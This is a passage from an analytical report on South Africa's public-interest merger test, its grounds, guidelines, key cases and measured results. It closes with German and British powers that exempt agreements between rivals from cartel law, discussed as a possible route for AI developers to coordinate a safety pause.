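The authorities must assess a merger's effect on the public interest whatever they conclude about competition, so this assessment can change the result in either direction. Suppose the only two makers of railway wheels want to merge, and one of them, the main employer in a poor town, would close without the merger. The authorities could allow the merger to save the jobs, even though it would leave customers with a single supplier. Or suppose a foreign company with no South African business wants to buy a local cannery, close it and import tinned fruit instead. Customers would have as many suppliers as before, but the authorities could still prohibit the purchase on public-interest grounds.

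The Act has no formula for weighing the public interest against competition. In the Harmony Gold/Gold Fields takeover case, the Competition Tribunal, which decides the largest mergers, held that the public-interest conclusion may be the opposite of the competition conclusion but must take it into account. South Africa's 2016 note to the OECD quotes this part of the ruling with approval. On this view, a benefit that justifies a slight loss of competition might not justify a monopoly.

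### The five grounds

Section 12A(3) lists the public interests that count. Parliament changed the list in the Competition Amendment Act 2018, and the changes took effect on 12 July 2019.

| The merger's effect on | What the amendment changed |
|---|---|
| A particular industrial sector or region | Nothing |
| Employment | Nothing |
| Small and medium-sized businesses, and firms that historically disadvantaged people own or control | Added medium-sized businesses; replaced the ability "to become competitive" with the ability to enter, take part in or expand within the market |
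| The ability of national industries to compete in international markets | Nothing |
| The spread of ownership, in particular ownership by historically disadvantaged people and workers | New ground |

"Historically disadvantaged" refers to people who suffered from discrimination under apartheid, chiefly black South Africans.

The list is closed, so the authorities cannot add a ground as the British government did for Lloyds. But the first ground is broad. The Competition Commission, which investigates mergers, interprets it to include pollution, carbon emissions and the supply of goods that affect constitutional rights.

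Before the amendment, the law already required a decision on the public interest even where a merger did not harm competition. In 2011, for example, the Tribunal attached conditions about jobs and local suppliers to Walmart's purchase of the retailer Massmart, which raised no competition concerns. *From monopoly to justice* (Ndamase, 2026) argues that the amendment fundamentally altered the review because the authorities had previously considered the public interest only after finding harm to competition, but the old wording does not support this. The amendment moved the public-interest duty into its own subsection, 12A(1A), and made it harder to treat as secondary, but the new ownership ground was the bigger change.

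### Apartheid and the aims of the Act

The ownership ground reflects an aim the Act has had since 1998. Its preamble says apartheid led to "excessive concentrations of ownership and control" and to unjust limits on who could take part in the economy. It also says the economy must be open to ownership by more South Africans, and that competition should balance the interests of workers, owners and consumers.

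When apartheid ended, five conglomerates owned 80% of the value of the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, according to Ndamase, and black people owned only 2% of private-sector assets. Earlier competition laws had done little about this. The 1955 statute did not control mergers at all, and the board that administered it could only advise a minister, who decided. The African National Congress, which won the first democratic election in 1994, had at first wanted to nationalise the conglomerates but came to prefer strong competition enforcement.

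This history helps explain why the Act puts social aims into merger control but leaves the decision to independent bodies. The drafters had seen the results when ministers ran competition policy.

The government that proposed the 2018 amendment thought progress had been too slow. Ebrahim Patel, the economic development minister, told the National Assembly that high concentration was keeping out new companies and investors. SAnews' *National Assembly passes Competition Amendment Bill* (2018) reports that the Assembly passed the bill by 194 votes to 83.

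### How the Commission applies the test

The Competition Commission of South Africa's *Revised Public Interest Guidelines Relating to Merger Control* (2024) explain how it assesses each ground separately:

1. It works out the merger's likely effect on that ground.
2. It decides whether the effect is substantial.
3. If so, it looks for a condition that would remedy the effect.
4. If no condition would, it may consider whether an equally weighty benefit on another ground makes up for the harm.

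The Commission asks whether an effect is more likely than not, and expects the companies to support their claims with evidence. If it finds no effect on a ground, or only a minor one, it does not assess that ground further.

The test for whether an effect is substantial depends on the public-interest ground. For employment, the Commission considers how many workers would lose their jobs, their share of the workforce, their skills and how easily they could find other work. It may exclude managers if they have good prospects elsewhere. The loss of fifty unskilled jobs in a town with few employers could therefore be substantial even if the loss of fifty management jobs in Johannesburg is not.

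Merging companies must disclose all dismissals for economic reasons that they have considered or made since merger talks began, even those they think are unrelated to the merger. The Commission will probably attribute these dismissals, and any in the year after completion, to the merger unless the companies prove otherwise. In October 2026, the Commission was seeking to revoke a merger approval for the first time, over an allegedly undisclosed cannery closure (Bizcommunity's *CompComm seeks historic revocation of Premier–RFG merger approval*).

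This presumption eases the problem of proof that arose in the Edeka case. South African officials don't have to work out alone which job losses a merger caused, because the companies hold the relevant records and bear the burden of proof. But the Commission looks mainly at jobs within the merging companies, so it may still miss losses at their competitors.

To defend substantial job losses, companies must have reached the number of job cuts by a rational process, given the Commission and the workers enough information, and shown an equally weighty public benefit. Rescuing a failing company can qualify, as can lower consumer prices that depend on the cuts. An ordinary cost saving that goes to shareholders would not be enough.

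A condition must address the specific harm, so a company that plans to close a factory cannot offer shares to black investors instead. To protect jobs, the Commission may require the companies to maintain a minimum workforce for up to five years, avoid job cuts for at least three years, or pay for retraining. To support small suppliers, it may require a development fund, but only new money counts towards it. A benefit on another public-interest ground can outweigh a harm only if the companies offer it as a condition that officials can measure and monitor. Many of these conditions would be hard to reconcile with the German ban on continuing supervision.

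The guidelines do not bind the Commission, the Tribunal or the courts, but anyone applying the public-interest grounds must take them into account. Ndamase supports the law's social aims but finds the guidance too vague. For example, it does not settle how to treat a merger that would save jobs at a failing company but reduce black ownership.

### Must every merger widen ownership?

The most disputed part of the guidelines concerns the new ownership ground, which the Competition Commission of South Africa reads as a "positive obligation" to promote a greater spread of ownership in every merger. On that reading, a merger that leaves ownership unchanged has a substantial effect on this ground and may be unjustifiable for that reason alone.

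The usual remedies are a share scheme that gives a broad group of workers 5–10% of the equity, or the sale of a 5–25% stake to historically disadvantaged people. The Commission may also accept other arrangements, such as an investment trust for a local community. The obligation extends to mergers between foreign companies if they have to notify South Africa.

The law firm Bowmans' *Final Guidelines on the revised approach to public interest in merger control* (2024) notes that it also applies to companies that already have substantial black or worker ownership. The stricter September 2023 draft would have required a 5% worker ownership scheme in many cases or, where black investors bought in instead, a stake of at least 25% plus one share.

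The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the amendment better than its text. The Commission can cite the preamble and the word "promotion" in the new ground. But section 12A(3) requires the authorities to "consider the effect" of a merger on five grounds, and it does not expressly require companies to improve any of them. On the other four grounds, the Commission stops its inquiry when it finds no effect. It is difficult to see why the same words should make the absence of an effect a failing on the new one.

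Business groups and lawyers have also complained that the amendment and the guidelines create uncertainty and discourage foreign investment. In its *Roundtable on recent developments in merger control standards* (2024), the Competition Commission of South Africa acknowledges this resistance and expects the courts to clarify the disputed points eventually. It also says the ownership ground is the main reason the share of mergers approved with conditions rose from about 12% to 38%.

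The Tribunal may take a more flexible view. Bowmans expects it to keep to the "holistic approach" of its Epiroc decision, which suggests that other public-interest benefits could make up for the lack of an ownership benefit.

### Who decides

The Commission investigates mergers and decides those of intermediate size, though the companies can ask the Tribunal to reconsider. Large mergers go from the Commission to the Tribunal, which decides them. The Competition Appeal Court hears appeals.

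Under section 18 of the Act, the trade and industry minister can take part "as a party" at all three levels to argue about the public-interest grounds (Acts Online). Once a large merger reaches the Tribunal, the minister has ten days to give notice (Acts Online, *Competition Tribunal Rules*). The minister can call for more protection of jobs but cannot impose it. The minister is not fully separate from the Tribunal, however, because the president appoints its members on the minister's recommendation (Department of Trade, Industry and Competition, *Minister Tau Welcomes Competition Tribunal Members*).

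The Commission and the Tribunal cannot decide certain bank mergers if the finance minister certifies that the public interest requires review under banking law alone. Section 18 does not require a competition report before the minister acts, unlike the British procedure in the Lloyds case. Since June 2023 the governor of the Reserve Bank, the country's central bank, has been able to remove some other financial transactions from merger review after consulting the Commission.

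### The Mediclinic judgment

The Constitutional Court, South Africa's highest court, considered the public-interest test in *Competition Commission of South Africa v Mediclinic Southern Africa (Pty) Ltd* (2021). Mediclinic owned 50 hospitals, including one in Potchefstroom. It wanted to buy control of a company whose two general hospitals in Klerksdorp, about 50 kilometres away, charged much less.

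The Tribunal prohibited the merger in January 2019. It found that the two towns belonged to one market, in which Mediclinic would have a share of about 63%, and that charges at the Klerksdorp hospitals would rise. It also found harm to the public interest under the sector-or-region ground, because patients without medical insurance, who had nobody to negotiate prices for them, would lose a cheaper option.

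A majority of the Competition Appeal Court reversed this. It treated the towns as separate markets and expected Mediclinic's greater efficiency to reduce the total cost of a hospital stay, despite its higher charges.

In October 2021 the Constitutional Court restored the prohibition by eight votes to two. Chief Justice Mogoeng held that an appeal court may overturn the findings of the Tribunal, a specialist body, only if the Tribunal misdirected itself or was clearly wrong, not merely because the court disagrees. Judges and competition authorities must also interpret section 12A in a way that promotes the constitution's Bill of Rights, which includes access to health care. A price rise that seems trivial to wealthy patients can seriously affect those who are poor and uninsured.

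Justice Theron, dissenting, thought the case was a factual dispute that did not belong in the Constitutional Court. The appeal court had recognised that uninsured patients were vulnerable but found that costs would fall. Unless that finding was wrong, the merger did not threaten anyone's access to health care. An academic commentary, *Merging the unmergeable*, criticises the majority for imposing constitutional interpretation without engaging with competition law principles.

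The judgment makes the Tribunal's decisions considerably harder to overturn on appeal. It also lets constitutional rights influence what counts as a substantial public interest, even though section 12A(3) does not list them. But the court did not have to choose between competition and the public interest, because the Tribunal had found that the merger harmed both.

The judgment also did not settle the argument about ownership. The Commission's guidelines quote Mogoeng's remarks on the concentration of ownership under apartheid, but the case arose under the old wording of section 12A, which had no ownership ground.

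### National security and foreign buyers

The 2018 amendment also provided for a separate national-security review in section 18A, which would apply only to foreign buyers. The president would appoint a committee of ministers and officials and publish a list of security interests and the industries they concern. When drawing up the list, the president would have to consider defence, critical infrastructure, espionage and the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, among other factors (Acts Online).

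A foreign company buying a business on the list would have to notify the committee as well as the Commission. The committee would normally have 60 days to decide whether the merger might harm national security. As with other foreign-investment screening, a government prohibition under section 18A would prevent the Commission and the Tribunal from approving the merger, but a merger the committee permitted would still need their approval.

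The procedure would also be less open than an ordinary merger case. The minister would have to publish the decision within 30 days and inform the National Assembly "in appropriate detail", but the section does not require a public hearing or an independent opinion.

Section 18A is not in force. The commencement dates in the South African Government's *Competition Amendment Act 18 of 2018* (2018) leave out section 14, which inserts section 18A. Chambers' legal guide *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026) reports that South Africa has no national-security review of acquisitions and that there is no indication of when one will start.

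## What has South Africa's public-interest test achieved?

South Africa's competition authorities have used the test to obtain a great many promises from merging companies, but there is much less evidence of what those promises achieved. The Competition Commission counts jobs, shares and supplier contracts when companies promise them, and a 2026 study of worker share schemes found that some had paid workers little or nothing.

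### From rare conditions to routine ones

The authorities were cautious at first. When Shell bought Tepco, a failing fuel company with black owners, the Competition Tribunal thought it should leave room for other laws that already dealt with the same social aims. In a 2010 case about the insurers Metropolitan and Momentum, it began requiring companies that planned job cuts to connect them to a specific efficiency and justify them with a public-interest reason.

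Between April 2002 and March 2016 the authorities finalised 4,529 mergers and attached public-interest conditions to 134 of them, according to South Africa's 2016 note to the OECD. That is less than 3%, but the Commission has no data on these conditions before 2007. In the years with data, the share was about 4.5%. The yearly number of mergers with these conditions rose from 4 to 20 in the year to March 2012.

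Conditions became routine after the 2018 amendment, which added the ownership ground. The table uses figures from the Competition Commission's *2023/24 Annual Report*.

| Year to March | Mergers finalised | Approved with conditions | Share with conditions | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 318 | 33 | 10% | 7 |
| 2021 | 225 | 34 | 15% | 2 |
| 2022 | 297 | 74 | 25% | 5 |
| 2023 | 258 | 68 | 26% | 1 |
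| 2024 | 266 | 126 | 47% | 1 |

These figures include conditions that protect competition, so the share with public-interest conditions is somewhat lower.

The table doesn't separate prohibitions by ground either. But only 16 of 1,364 mergers were prohibited in five years, so prohibitions on public-interest grounds alone must be very rare, and the test works almost entirely through conditions on approved mergers.

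### What the totals count

In the year to March 2024, the Competition Commission reported a net saving of 4,902 jobs from 30 mergers. It counted 3,237 jobs saved and 1,708 that companies intended to create, then subtracted 43 lost, so about a third of the total were jobs that did not exist yet.

The Commission took these numbers from the conditions, not from later payrolls. It left out temporary bans on dismissals, which may have protected more people. But a company that never meant to dismiss anyone loses nothing by promising to keep its workforce. As in the Edeka case, nobody can observe how many people the company would have employed without the condition.

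The totals in money are harder still to interpret. The Competition Commission of South Africa told a United Nations meeting in 2024 that public-interest interventions had produced outcomes worth about 178 billion rand (R178 billion, or roughly $10 billion) since January 2019. The Commission's spokesperson, Makunga (2025), in *Merger regulations level economy playing field*, gave a breakdown for 2019 to 2025:

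- R16 billion in transactions with historically disadvantaged people
- more than R60 billion in worker share schemes
- more than R130 billion in support for small and black-owned businesses, through purchasing, training, capital spending and supplier development

The sum combines different kinds of money. If a retailer promises to buy R1 billion of goods from small suppliers, the suppliers still have to pay for materials and wages, and the retailer might have bought some of the goods from them anyway. The sum roughly shows the size of the commitments, but the benefit to workers and suppliers could be far smaller.

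### Walmart and Massmart

In May 2011 the Tribunal approved the American retailer Walmart's purchase of the South African chain Massmart on conditions that the companies had offered. These included a R100 million programme to develop local suppliers and training in how to do business with Walmart.

A trade union, SACCAWU, appealed, and three government ministers asked the Competition Appeal Court to set the approval aside. The government feared that Massmart would replace local goods with imports once Walmart owned it, and that small manufacturers would then lose orders and cut jobs.

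The court let the purchase stand but made the conditions stricter. Massmart had to take back 503 workers, whom the union said the company had dismissed to make the sale more attractive. The court also called for separate studies on how to help suppliers. Studies from both the companies and their opponents found that a supplier development fund would work best, and the court ordered Massmart to allocate up to R200 million to such a fund over five years.

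The R200 million was twice what the companies had originally offered for supplier development. The studies agreed on the type of remedy, but it is difficult to see how anyone could have calculated the right amount, because it depended on how many orders the merger would move abroad, which nobody could know in 2012. Such a round figure looks more like a judgment about what was reasonable than a calculation.

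The order to reinstate the workers was much easier to justify and to check than the supplier fund. It concerned 503 people who had already lost their jobs, and checking it only required finding out whether Massmart had taken them back. A fund can spend all its money without keeping any supplier in business, so tracking its spending doesn't show whether it worked.

### Burger King

In 2021 the Commission prohibited the investor ECP Africa from buying Burger King's South African business and a meat plant. Its only objection was that the purchase would have greatly reduced the stake that historically disadvantaged people held in the business. The companies went to the Tribunal, which approved the purchase with conditions after a settlement with the Commission.

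Because of the settlement, the Tribunal never had to decide whether a loss of black ownership is enough to prohibit a merger that does not harm competition. Four years later, it had still not ruled properly on what the ownership ground means, according to *Beyond the ESOP*, an article by Webber Wentzel, a law firm that advises merging companies.

A prohibition like this can hurt the people it is supposed to help. If black shareholders can sell only to other black investors, they will have fewer bidders and probably get a lower price. Banks may also lend them less to buy the shares. But if shareholders can sell to anyone, an increase in black ownership may last only until the next sale. The trade committee of the Parliament of South Africa (2025) has proposed lock-in periods for historically disadvantaged partners, which would prolong the increase but make the shares harder to sell.

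### Vodacom and Maziv

Vodacom, South Africa's largest mobile operator, announced in November 2021 that it wanted to buy 30% of Maziv, with an option to raise its stake to 40%. Maziv owns Vumatel, which has the country's largest home fibre network. It also owns Dark Fibre Africa, which rents out cables that other companies connect to their own equipment. Dark Fibre Africa has more than 80% of its market, and Vodacom's mobile competitors need its cables to link their masts.

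The Competition Tribunal (2025) prohibited the merger in October 2024, as the Commission had recommended. It gave particular weight to documents the companies had written in the ordinary course of business, before they had a case to argue. Maziv's parent company treated the merger in those documents as a defence against Vodacom, which might otherwise build up its own fibre business or start a national price war.

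Vodacom also sells home internet over its mobile network. In many areas Vumatel has the only fibre, so wireless internet is the only competition it is likely to face. The Tribunal thought that Vodacom would compete less aggressively there once it owned a large part of Maziv. It also expected the merged companies to have the ability and the incentive to treat Vodacom's competitors badly when those competitors rented cables.

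The companies had promised to extend broadband to poorer areas and to connect schools and police stations for free. The Tribunal found that most of these benefits did not depend on the merger. Vodacom's licences or the conditions of an earlier merger already required some of them. Competition would probably bring about others, because the market in wealthy areas was saturated and the first company to lay fibre in a new area gains a lasting advantage. Vodacom had advertised an investment of up to R14 billion, but the Tribunal pointed out that much of this was existing assets that Vodacom would transfer to Maziv.

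The Tribunal concluded that the harm to competition would be permanent and that the remaining benefits would be temporary.

The trade and industry minister, Parks Tau, objected that the country would lose the promised benefits, Daily Investor reported. His department filed its own appeal on 27 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Trade, Industry and Competition submitted appeal against ruling*. Before the Tribunal, the department had argued only about the public interest and said it would accept the Tribunal's findings on competition.

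The companies then negotiated with the Commission. They agreed to further limit Vodacom's influence over Maziv and spend more on infrastructure, and the Commission stopped opposing the appeal. The Competition Appeal Court heard the case on 22 July 2025 (Odendaal, 2025, *Vodacom/Maziv deal gets thumbs up*) and approved the merger in August on the revised conditions.

*Evaluating the public interest effects of a merger* (2025), by the law firm Werksmans, explains two errors that the court found in the Tribunal's decision. First, the Tribunal had misread some of the strategy documents when it decided that the benefits did not depend on the merger. Second, it had looked for consumer benefits under the five public-interest grounds rather than considering them in the competition assessment.

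The court also confirmed that the authorities must assess the public-interest grounds both individually and together. If the result conflicts with their conclusion on competition, they must rationally explain how they weighed the two, although the court accepted that no mathematical method exists for weighing them.

The court's first criticism is not entirely convincing, at least as Werksmans reports it. The court thought the promised connections "may not have been realised" without the merger. That is a low standard, since almost any investment might not happen. The Tribunal had considered what fibre companies would do if the merger failed and concluded that they had strong commercial reasons to build in poorer areas.

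The approval doesn't show that the Tribunal was wrong to reject the original merger, because the court was considering a different set of conditions. The Commission, which had argued for prohibition, had also changed sides by the time of the hearing. This left the court more dependent on an agreement between the companies, the Commission and the minister.

It will take years to find out who was right. New fibre lines and connected schools will be easy to count, but higher internet prices will be harder to attribute to the merger, because nobody will know what Vodacom would have charged if it had stayed a competitor.

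### What happened after approval

The Competition Commission of South Africa has to monitor every condition, including those the Tribunal imposed. In 2024 it was monitoring at least 480 conditions and looking for ways to manage the workload, such as getting more resources and giving advice to prevent complaints. It gave no figure for how many companies had broken their conditions. Its attempt to revoke the approval of the Premier–RFG food merger in 2026 was the first of its kind, which could mean that serious breaches are rare or that the Commission seldom finds them.

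Some conditions are easy to check. When Heineken bought the drinks company Distell, it had to sell its Strongbow cider business in South Africa to a buyer majority-owned by historically disadvantaged people. In August 2023 the Commission approved a sale to Cider House, in which they own 67%. It also required that these owners play a meaningful role in running the business, which is much harder to verify.

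Other conditions last a long time. When the Japanese company Kansai bought the South African manufacturer Freeworld, for example, it had to promise to keep making decorative paint in the country for ten years. Monitoring such a promise means checking the same factory for years, possibly long after the officials who negotiated it have left.

The best evidence on results concerns worker share schemes. In April 2026 the Commission published a study of 15 schemes that it had obtained as merger conditions between the financial years 2019/20 and 2022/23. According to Werksmans' *How the Competition Commission's ESOP impact study may shape future mergers* (2026), 11 of them depended on a notional loan. Workers pay nothing upfront, but the scheme owes the company the price of the shares and repays it out of future dividends. Workers receive only the part of each dividend left after the repayment.

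Six of the 11 schemes also had to pay interest, even though no cash had changed hands. Suppose a scheme owes R100 million at 10% interest and receives R6 million in dividends in a year. If R1 million goes to workers, the other R5 million covers only half the interest, and the debt grows to R105 million. The Commission found that in most schemes of this kind the dividends did not cover the interest. If the company paid no dividend, the debt kept growing.

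So a worker can be part-owner of a company for years and receive almost nothing. The R60 billion total for worker share schemes is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because a scheme can owe nearly as much as its shares are worth. The study also found that many workers did not understand their schemes, and that the trustees they nominated often had neither the training nor the seat on the company's board needed to represent them well.

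The Commission now recommends interest-free loans, discounts on shares, training for workers and trustees, and a right for workers' representatives to nominate a director. These are sensible changes, and the Commission deserves credit for publishing unflattering results about its own conditions. But it had required such schemes for several years before checking how they worked.

Fifteen schemes are a small sample, and the findings don't cover supplier funds or job guarantees. Webber Wentzel's *The transformative power of Employee Share Ownership Policies (ESOPs)* gives a much larger figure of 211,000 employees, but that figure reflects the spread of worker share schemes in general since 2019, so it doesn't measure what merger conditions have achieved.

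### Uncertainty and bargaining

Many complaints from business are about the ownership conditions. Webber Wentzel says that the Commission rigidly applied its strict reading of the ownership ground from 2021, and that the worker share schemes it demanded made some deals too expensive or impractical.

If a merger does not harm black ownership, such a condition works rather like a tax on merging. It may serve a good cause, but companies accept it because they need approval, and companies that never merge do not face it.

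Critics also object to how companies and the Commission agree on conditions. ThinkSet's *Has the Public Interest Factor in South Africa's Merger Guidelines Gone Too Far?* (2025), an article in a consulting firm's magazine, observes that companies usually bargain with the Commission instead of challenging it. A long case may cost them more than the concession. Once they agree, the Tribunal has limited room to change the conditions, and no court rules on the limits of the Commission's powers.

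Two senior judges have joined the criticism. David Unterhalter, of the Supreme Court of Appeal, said that South Africa had begun to let the public interest "consume almost the entirety of what merger control is about". Dennis Davis, a former head of the Competition Appeal Court, wrote that the Commission's approach had too often led to rent seeking (using the process to obtain money or favours) rather than to a more inclusive economy.

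Makunga replies that the Competition Act lists the factors the Commission must consider, that the Commission consulted the public on its 2024 guidelines, and that it announces all its decisions. The Tribunal and the appeal court also hear challenges in public. In these respects the South African test is more open than Britain's national-security reviews.

Makunga also denies that reviews are slow. Of the 1,364 mergers, only 24 took the Commission more than 120 days. The most straightforward cases took 14 days on average in the year to March 2025, but that average may cover few mergers, since the Commission had put only 4 of 263 cases in this category a year earlier. The figures also leave out the time large mergers spend at the Tribunal and in court. The Vodacom case took almost four years in total, and Ghost Mail, a financial newsletter, put the case record at nearly 22,000 pages.

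Supporters of the Commission add that critics have produced no solid evidence of harm and have brought no legal challenge to its reasoning. The first point is fair, because although companies notified only 268 mergers in the year to March 2024, down from 302 four years earlier, the pandemic and a weak economy could easily explain such a small fall. The second point is weaker, because a company that accepts a doubtful demand to avoid a long case will not challenge it.

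Bargaining also makes the process less open, despite the public hearings. The parliamentary committee asked for an end to "the secrecy" about which historically disadvantaged investors benefit from approved mergers, and for details of the loans they use. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a condition has spread ownership widely or helped a few well-connected people.

The Commission may be becoming more flexible. Webber Wentzel report that the Commission has recently dropped the demand for a share scheme in some mergers that left black ownership unchanged, or accepted promises about jobs, suppliers or investment instead. But Chambers' 2026 guide still describes the stricter reading as the Commission's current position. In the Vodacom case, the appeal court considered the public-interest grounds together, which favours flexibility.

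Others think the test has achieved too little. Ndamase, who finds the guidance too vague, also argues that South African law has endorsed the public interest mostly in words and that ministers have too much discretion. Ndamase wants institutions to be more independent so that the law can do more to change who takes part in the economy. The parliamentary committee was worried about an apparent lack of transformation. It urged the Commission to be more "activist" and asked for a robust system to track what happens after mergers.

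South Africa's economy remains highly concentrated, although with some positive trends, according to a Commission report described in *Economy still highly concentrated, but positive trends abound, report shows* (Bulbulia, 2026). This is only weak evidence against the test, because merger control applies only when companies merge. A company that became dominant under apartheid and has bought nothing since has never been subject to the test.

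## Which overrides cover agreements between rivals?

Most of the powers described so far apply only to mergers. If three AI developers agree to delay a dangerous kind of training but remain independent companies, there is no merger to review, so Germany's section 42, Britain's intervention notices and South Africa's section 12A do not apply. The agreement falls under the cartel ban, and the companies would need an override of that ban.

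In Germany, two competitors can ask the economics minister to let them merge, but since 2005 they have not been able to ask for permission to cooperate, even for six months. They can still rely on a general exception that Germany copied from EU law. It applies if the agreement improves production or distribution or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the gain, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves some competition in the market (Budzinski and Stöhr, *Ministererlaubnis für Kartellfälle*, 2020). The exception works like an efficiency defence within competition law. A safety agreement might struggle to qualify, since much of the benefit would go to people who never buy the product.

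### Germany's ministerial cartels

Until 2005, section 8 of the GWB let the minister exempt an agreement from the cartel ban if the restriction was exceptionally necessary for overriding reasons concerning the economy as a whole and the common good, or if most companies in an industry were in immediate danger of failing. Unlike section 42, section 8 did not require an opinion from the Monopolies Commission.

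Ministers permitted only four such cartels, and last used the power in 1984 to extend one of them.

| Companies | Start | What they agreed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour mills | 1955 | Quotas, prices, discounts and capacity limits, to reduce overcapacity | The cartel ended in 1971 |
| Suppliers of heavy heating oil | 1959 | To base German prices on the world market price, because of coal's importance to the economy | It fell apart within a year because the members' interests differed |
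| Cigarette makers | 1971 | To reduce or stop television advertising, to protect public health | A law banned tobacco advertising on radio and television in 1975 |
| Drug companies | 1981 | To limit free samples of medicines, for safety and to hold down health costs | A law regulated samples in 1986 |

The cigarette agreement most resembles an AI safety agreement, because competitors together gave up something profitable to protect other people's health. Budzinski and Stöhr consider it the only one of the four in which less competition could plausibly have served the stated goal. But they suspect that the cigarette makers hoped to prevent a legal ban. They think parliament should have banned the advertising directly if it was harmful enough. Competitors who meet to discuss advertising may find it easier to collude on other matters, and they may have a weaker incentive to develop less harmful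 products.

One could judge the agreement more kindly, because parliament took four more years to pass the ban and the companies may have advertised less in the meantime.

The drug companies' agreement was more suspicious. Free samples were one of the few ways these companies still competed, so giving out fewer was in their own interest. Budzinski and Stöhr think the agreement probably helped keep the prices of generic medicines high, although one of its official aims was to reduce health costs. A coordinated pause would invite the same suspicion.

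The federal government gave three reasons for abolishing section 8: European law takes precedence for agreements with cross-border effects, ministers had hardly used the power, and it was hard to imagine an overriding public interest in a purely local cartel. The first reason would matter a great deal for AI, because an agreement between frontier AI developers would almost certainly affect trade between EU countries. A German permission could not protect it from the EU's cartel ban.

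The second reason is weaker. Budzinski and Stöhr point out that the government took the rare use of section 8 as a sign that the section was irrelevant, but has defended section 42 by arguing that a rarely used power does little harm.

### Is a permitted cartel less harmful than a permitted merger?

Budzinski and Stöhr argue that permitting a cartel is usually better than permitting a merger, mainly because a cartel can end. Merged companies combine their offices, staff and factories, and German law has no procedure for separating them again if the promised benefit does not appear. A permission to cooperate can expire after a few years, and the minister can refuse to renew it. A cartel can also cover a single matter, such as advertising, while merged companies stop competing with each other altogether.

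They think some of the mergers that ministers authorised could have been temporary agreements instead. Miba and Zollern might have preserved their know-how by cooperating for a limited time. The Greifswald university hospital, which needed more patients to keep its status, could have reached the necessary numbers by working with the district hospital instead of buying it.

Their argument is less convincing for Edeka and Kaiser's Tengelmann. They report that Edeka dismissed many of its own employees after the merger, which two separate companies would have had less reason to do. But the owner of Kaiser's Tengelmann wanted to leave the business, and a cooperation agreement would not have changed that.

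Cartels also have disadvantages that mergers lack. A merger usually involves two companies, whereas a cartel tends to cover most of a market. Companies that lawfully coordinate one thing may start to coordinate others without discussing them. Budzinski and Stöhr also worry that ministers would permit cartels too readily because cartels seem milder than mergers.

The historical record on duration is mixed as well. The flour mills' permission had a time limit from the start, yet the cartel lasted 16 years. In a larger example from the OECD note, governments long allowed shipping lines to coordinate through "conferences" because they thought this was necessary for reliable transport. The conferences led to persistent coordination on prices, and several jurisdictions, including the EU, eventually abolished the exemptions. An expiry date is useful only if the government is willing to let the permission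 expire, and companies that profit from the permission will argue for an extension.

Budzinski and Stöhr would therefore bring back permitted cartels only under strict conditions. The companies would have to pass in court the same four-step test that the two economists propose for mergers, and each permission would have an end date and a built-in evaluation. The new power would also have to replace ministerial authorisation of mergers. Without these safeguards, they would prefer to have neither permitted cartels nor ministerial authorisation.

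### Britain's exclusion orders

Britain has kept a power of this kind and uses it fairly often. Under Schedule 3 of its Competition Act 1998, a minister can make an order excluding an agreement, or a category of agreements, from the cartel ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The order can limit the exclusion to particular circumstances. It can also treat the ban as never having applied, which protects companies that had to start cooperating before the minister made the order.

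The early orders concerned defence. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2006* (2006) let companies cooperate on maintaining and repairing the Royal Navy's surface warships. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2007* (2007) covered guided weapons other than torpedoes. It applied to "Team CW", the minister and the companies the minister had designated in an agreement. It also lifted the ban on abusing a dominant position.

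*The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2008* similarly excluded some agreements on nuclear submarines from competition law. Companies qualified if they had a relevant skill, such as building reactors, and the minister had designated them. Their agreements had to protect Britain's essential security interests and could restrict competition only in work that used those skills.

*The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012* works differently because it relies on a plan made before an emergency. The government and fuel companies agree on a protocol for distributing fuel, which takes effect only when the minister decides there is a serious disruption or a threat of one. Fuel companies can then make agreements to carry out the protocol, but only while the disruption lasts.

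The business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, activated the protocol in September 2021, when a shortage of lorry drivers led to panic buying at petrol stations. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain suspends competition law for fuel sector* (2021), this let oil companies share information to improve supply. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Panic at the pumps* notes that the government needed no new legislation. A government that wanted to prepare for dangerous AI capabilities could copy this arrangement, which would give officials time to negotiate the terms before an emergency.

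During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government issued six orders within a year. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Revocations)* (2021) records when they ended. The table also includes the defence and fuel orders and a later order for carbon dioxide.

| Subject | In force from | End |
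|---|---|---|
| Surface warship repair | 3 April 2006 | No expiry date in the order |
| Guided weapons | 3 August 2007 | Revoked 30 December 2011 |
| Nuclear submarines | 1 September 2008 | No expiry date in the order |
| Fuel emergencies | 28 March 2012 | No expiry date, but each activation ends with the disruption |
| Groceries, first order | 28 March 2020 | Revoked 8 October 2020 |
| Health services in England | 28 March 2020 | Revoked in 2021 |
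| Isle of Wight ferries | 28 March 2020 | Revoked in 2021 |
| Health services in Wales | 21 April 2020 | Revoked in 2021 |
| Dairy produce | 2020 | Expired 1 August 2020 |
| Groceries, second order | 11 January 2021 | Expired 31 March 2021 |
| Carbon dioxide | 15 November 2021 | Expired 31 January 2022 |

The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) (Revocation) Order 2011* revoked the weapons order.

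The first grocery order shows how narrowly a minister can define an exclusion. *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020) listed what supermarkets and their suppliers could do together. They could limit how much each customer bought, share staff, exchange information about stocks and shortages, and coordinate opening hours or deliveries to vulnerable people, but not share information about costs or prices. The agreement also had to be aimed at preventing or reducing disruption caused by the virus.

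The companies had 14 days to tell the minister when the agreement was made, who made it, what it did and which groceries it covered. The minister had to publish a register of these agreements. When the disruption was over, the minister had to announce an end date at least 28 days ahead.

The government made this order on 27 March 2020, and it took effect the next day. It also covered agreements made since 1 March. Parliament had no chance to vote on it first.

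The emergency orders mostly ended when they should have. The government ended the later ones with the approval of the businesses concerned, but held no formal consultation in which customers could comment. But the companies do not seem to have fought to keep their exclusions, perhaps because most of the permitted activities made little money.

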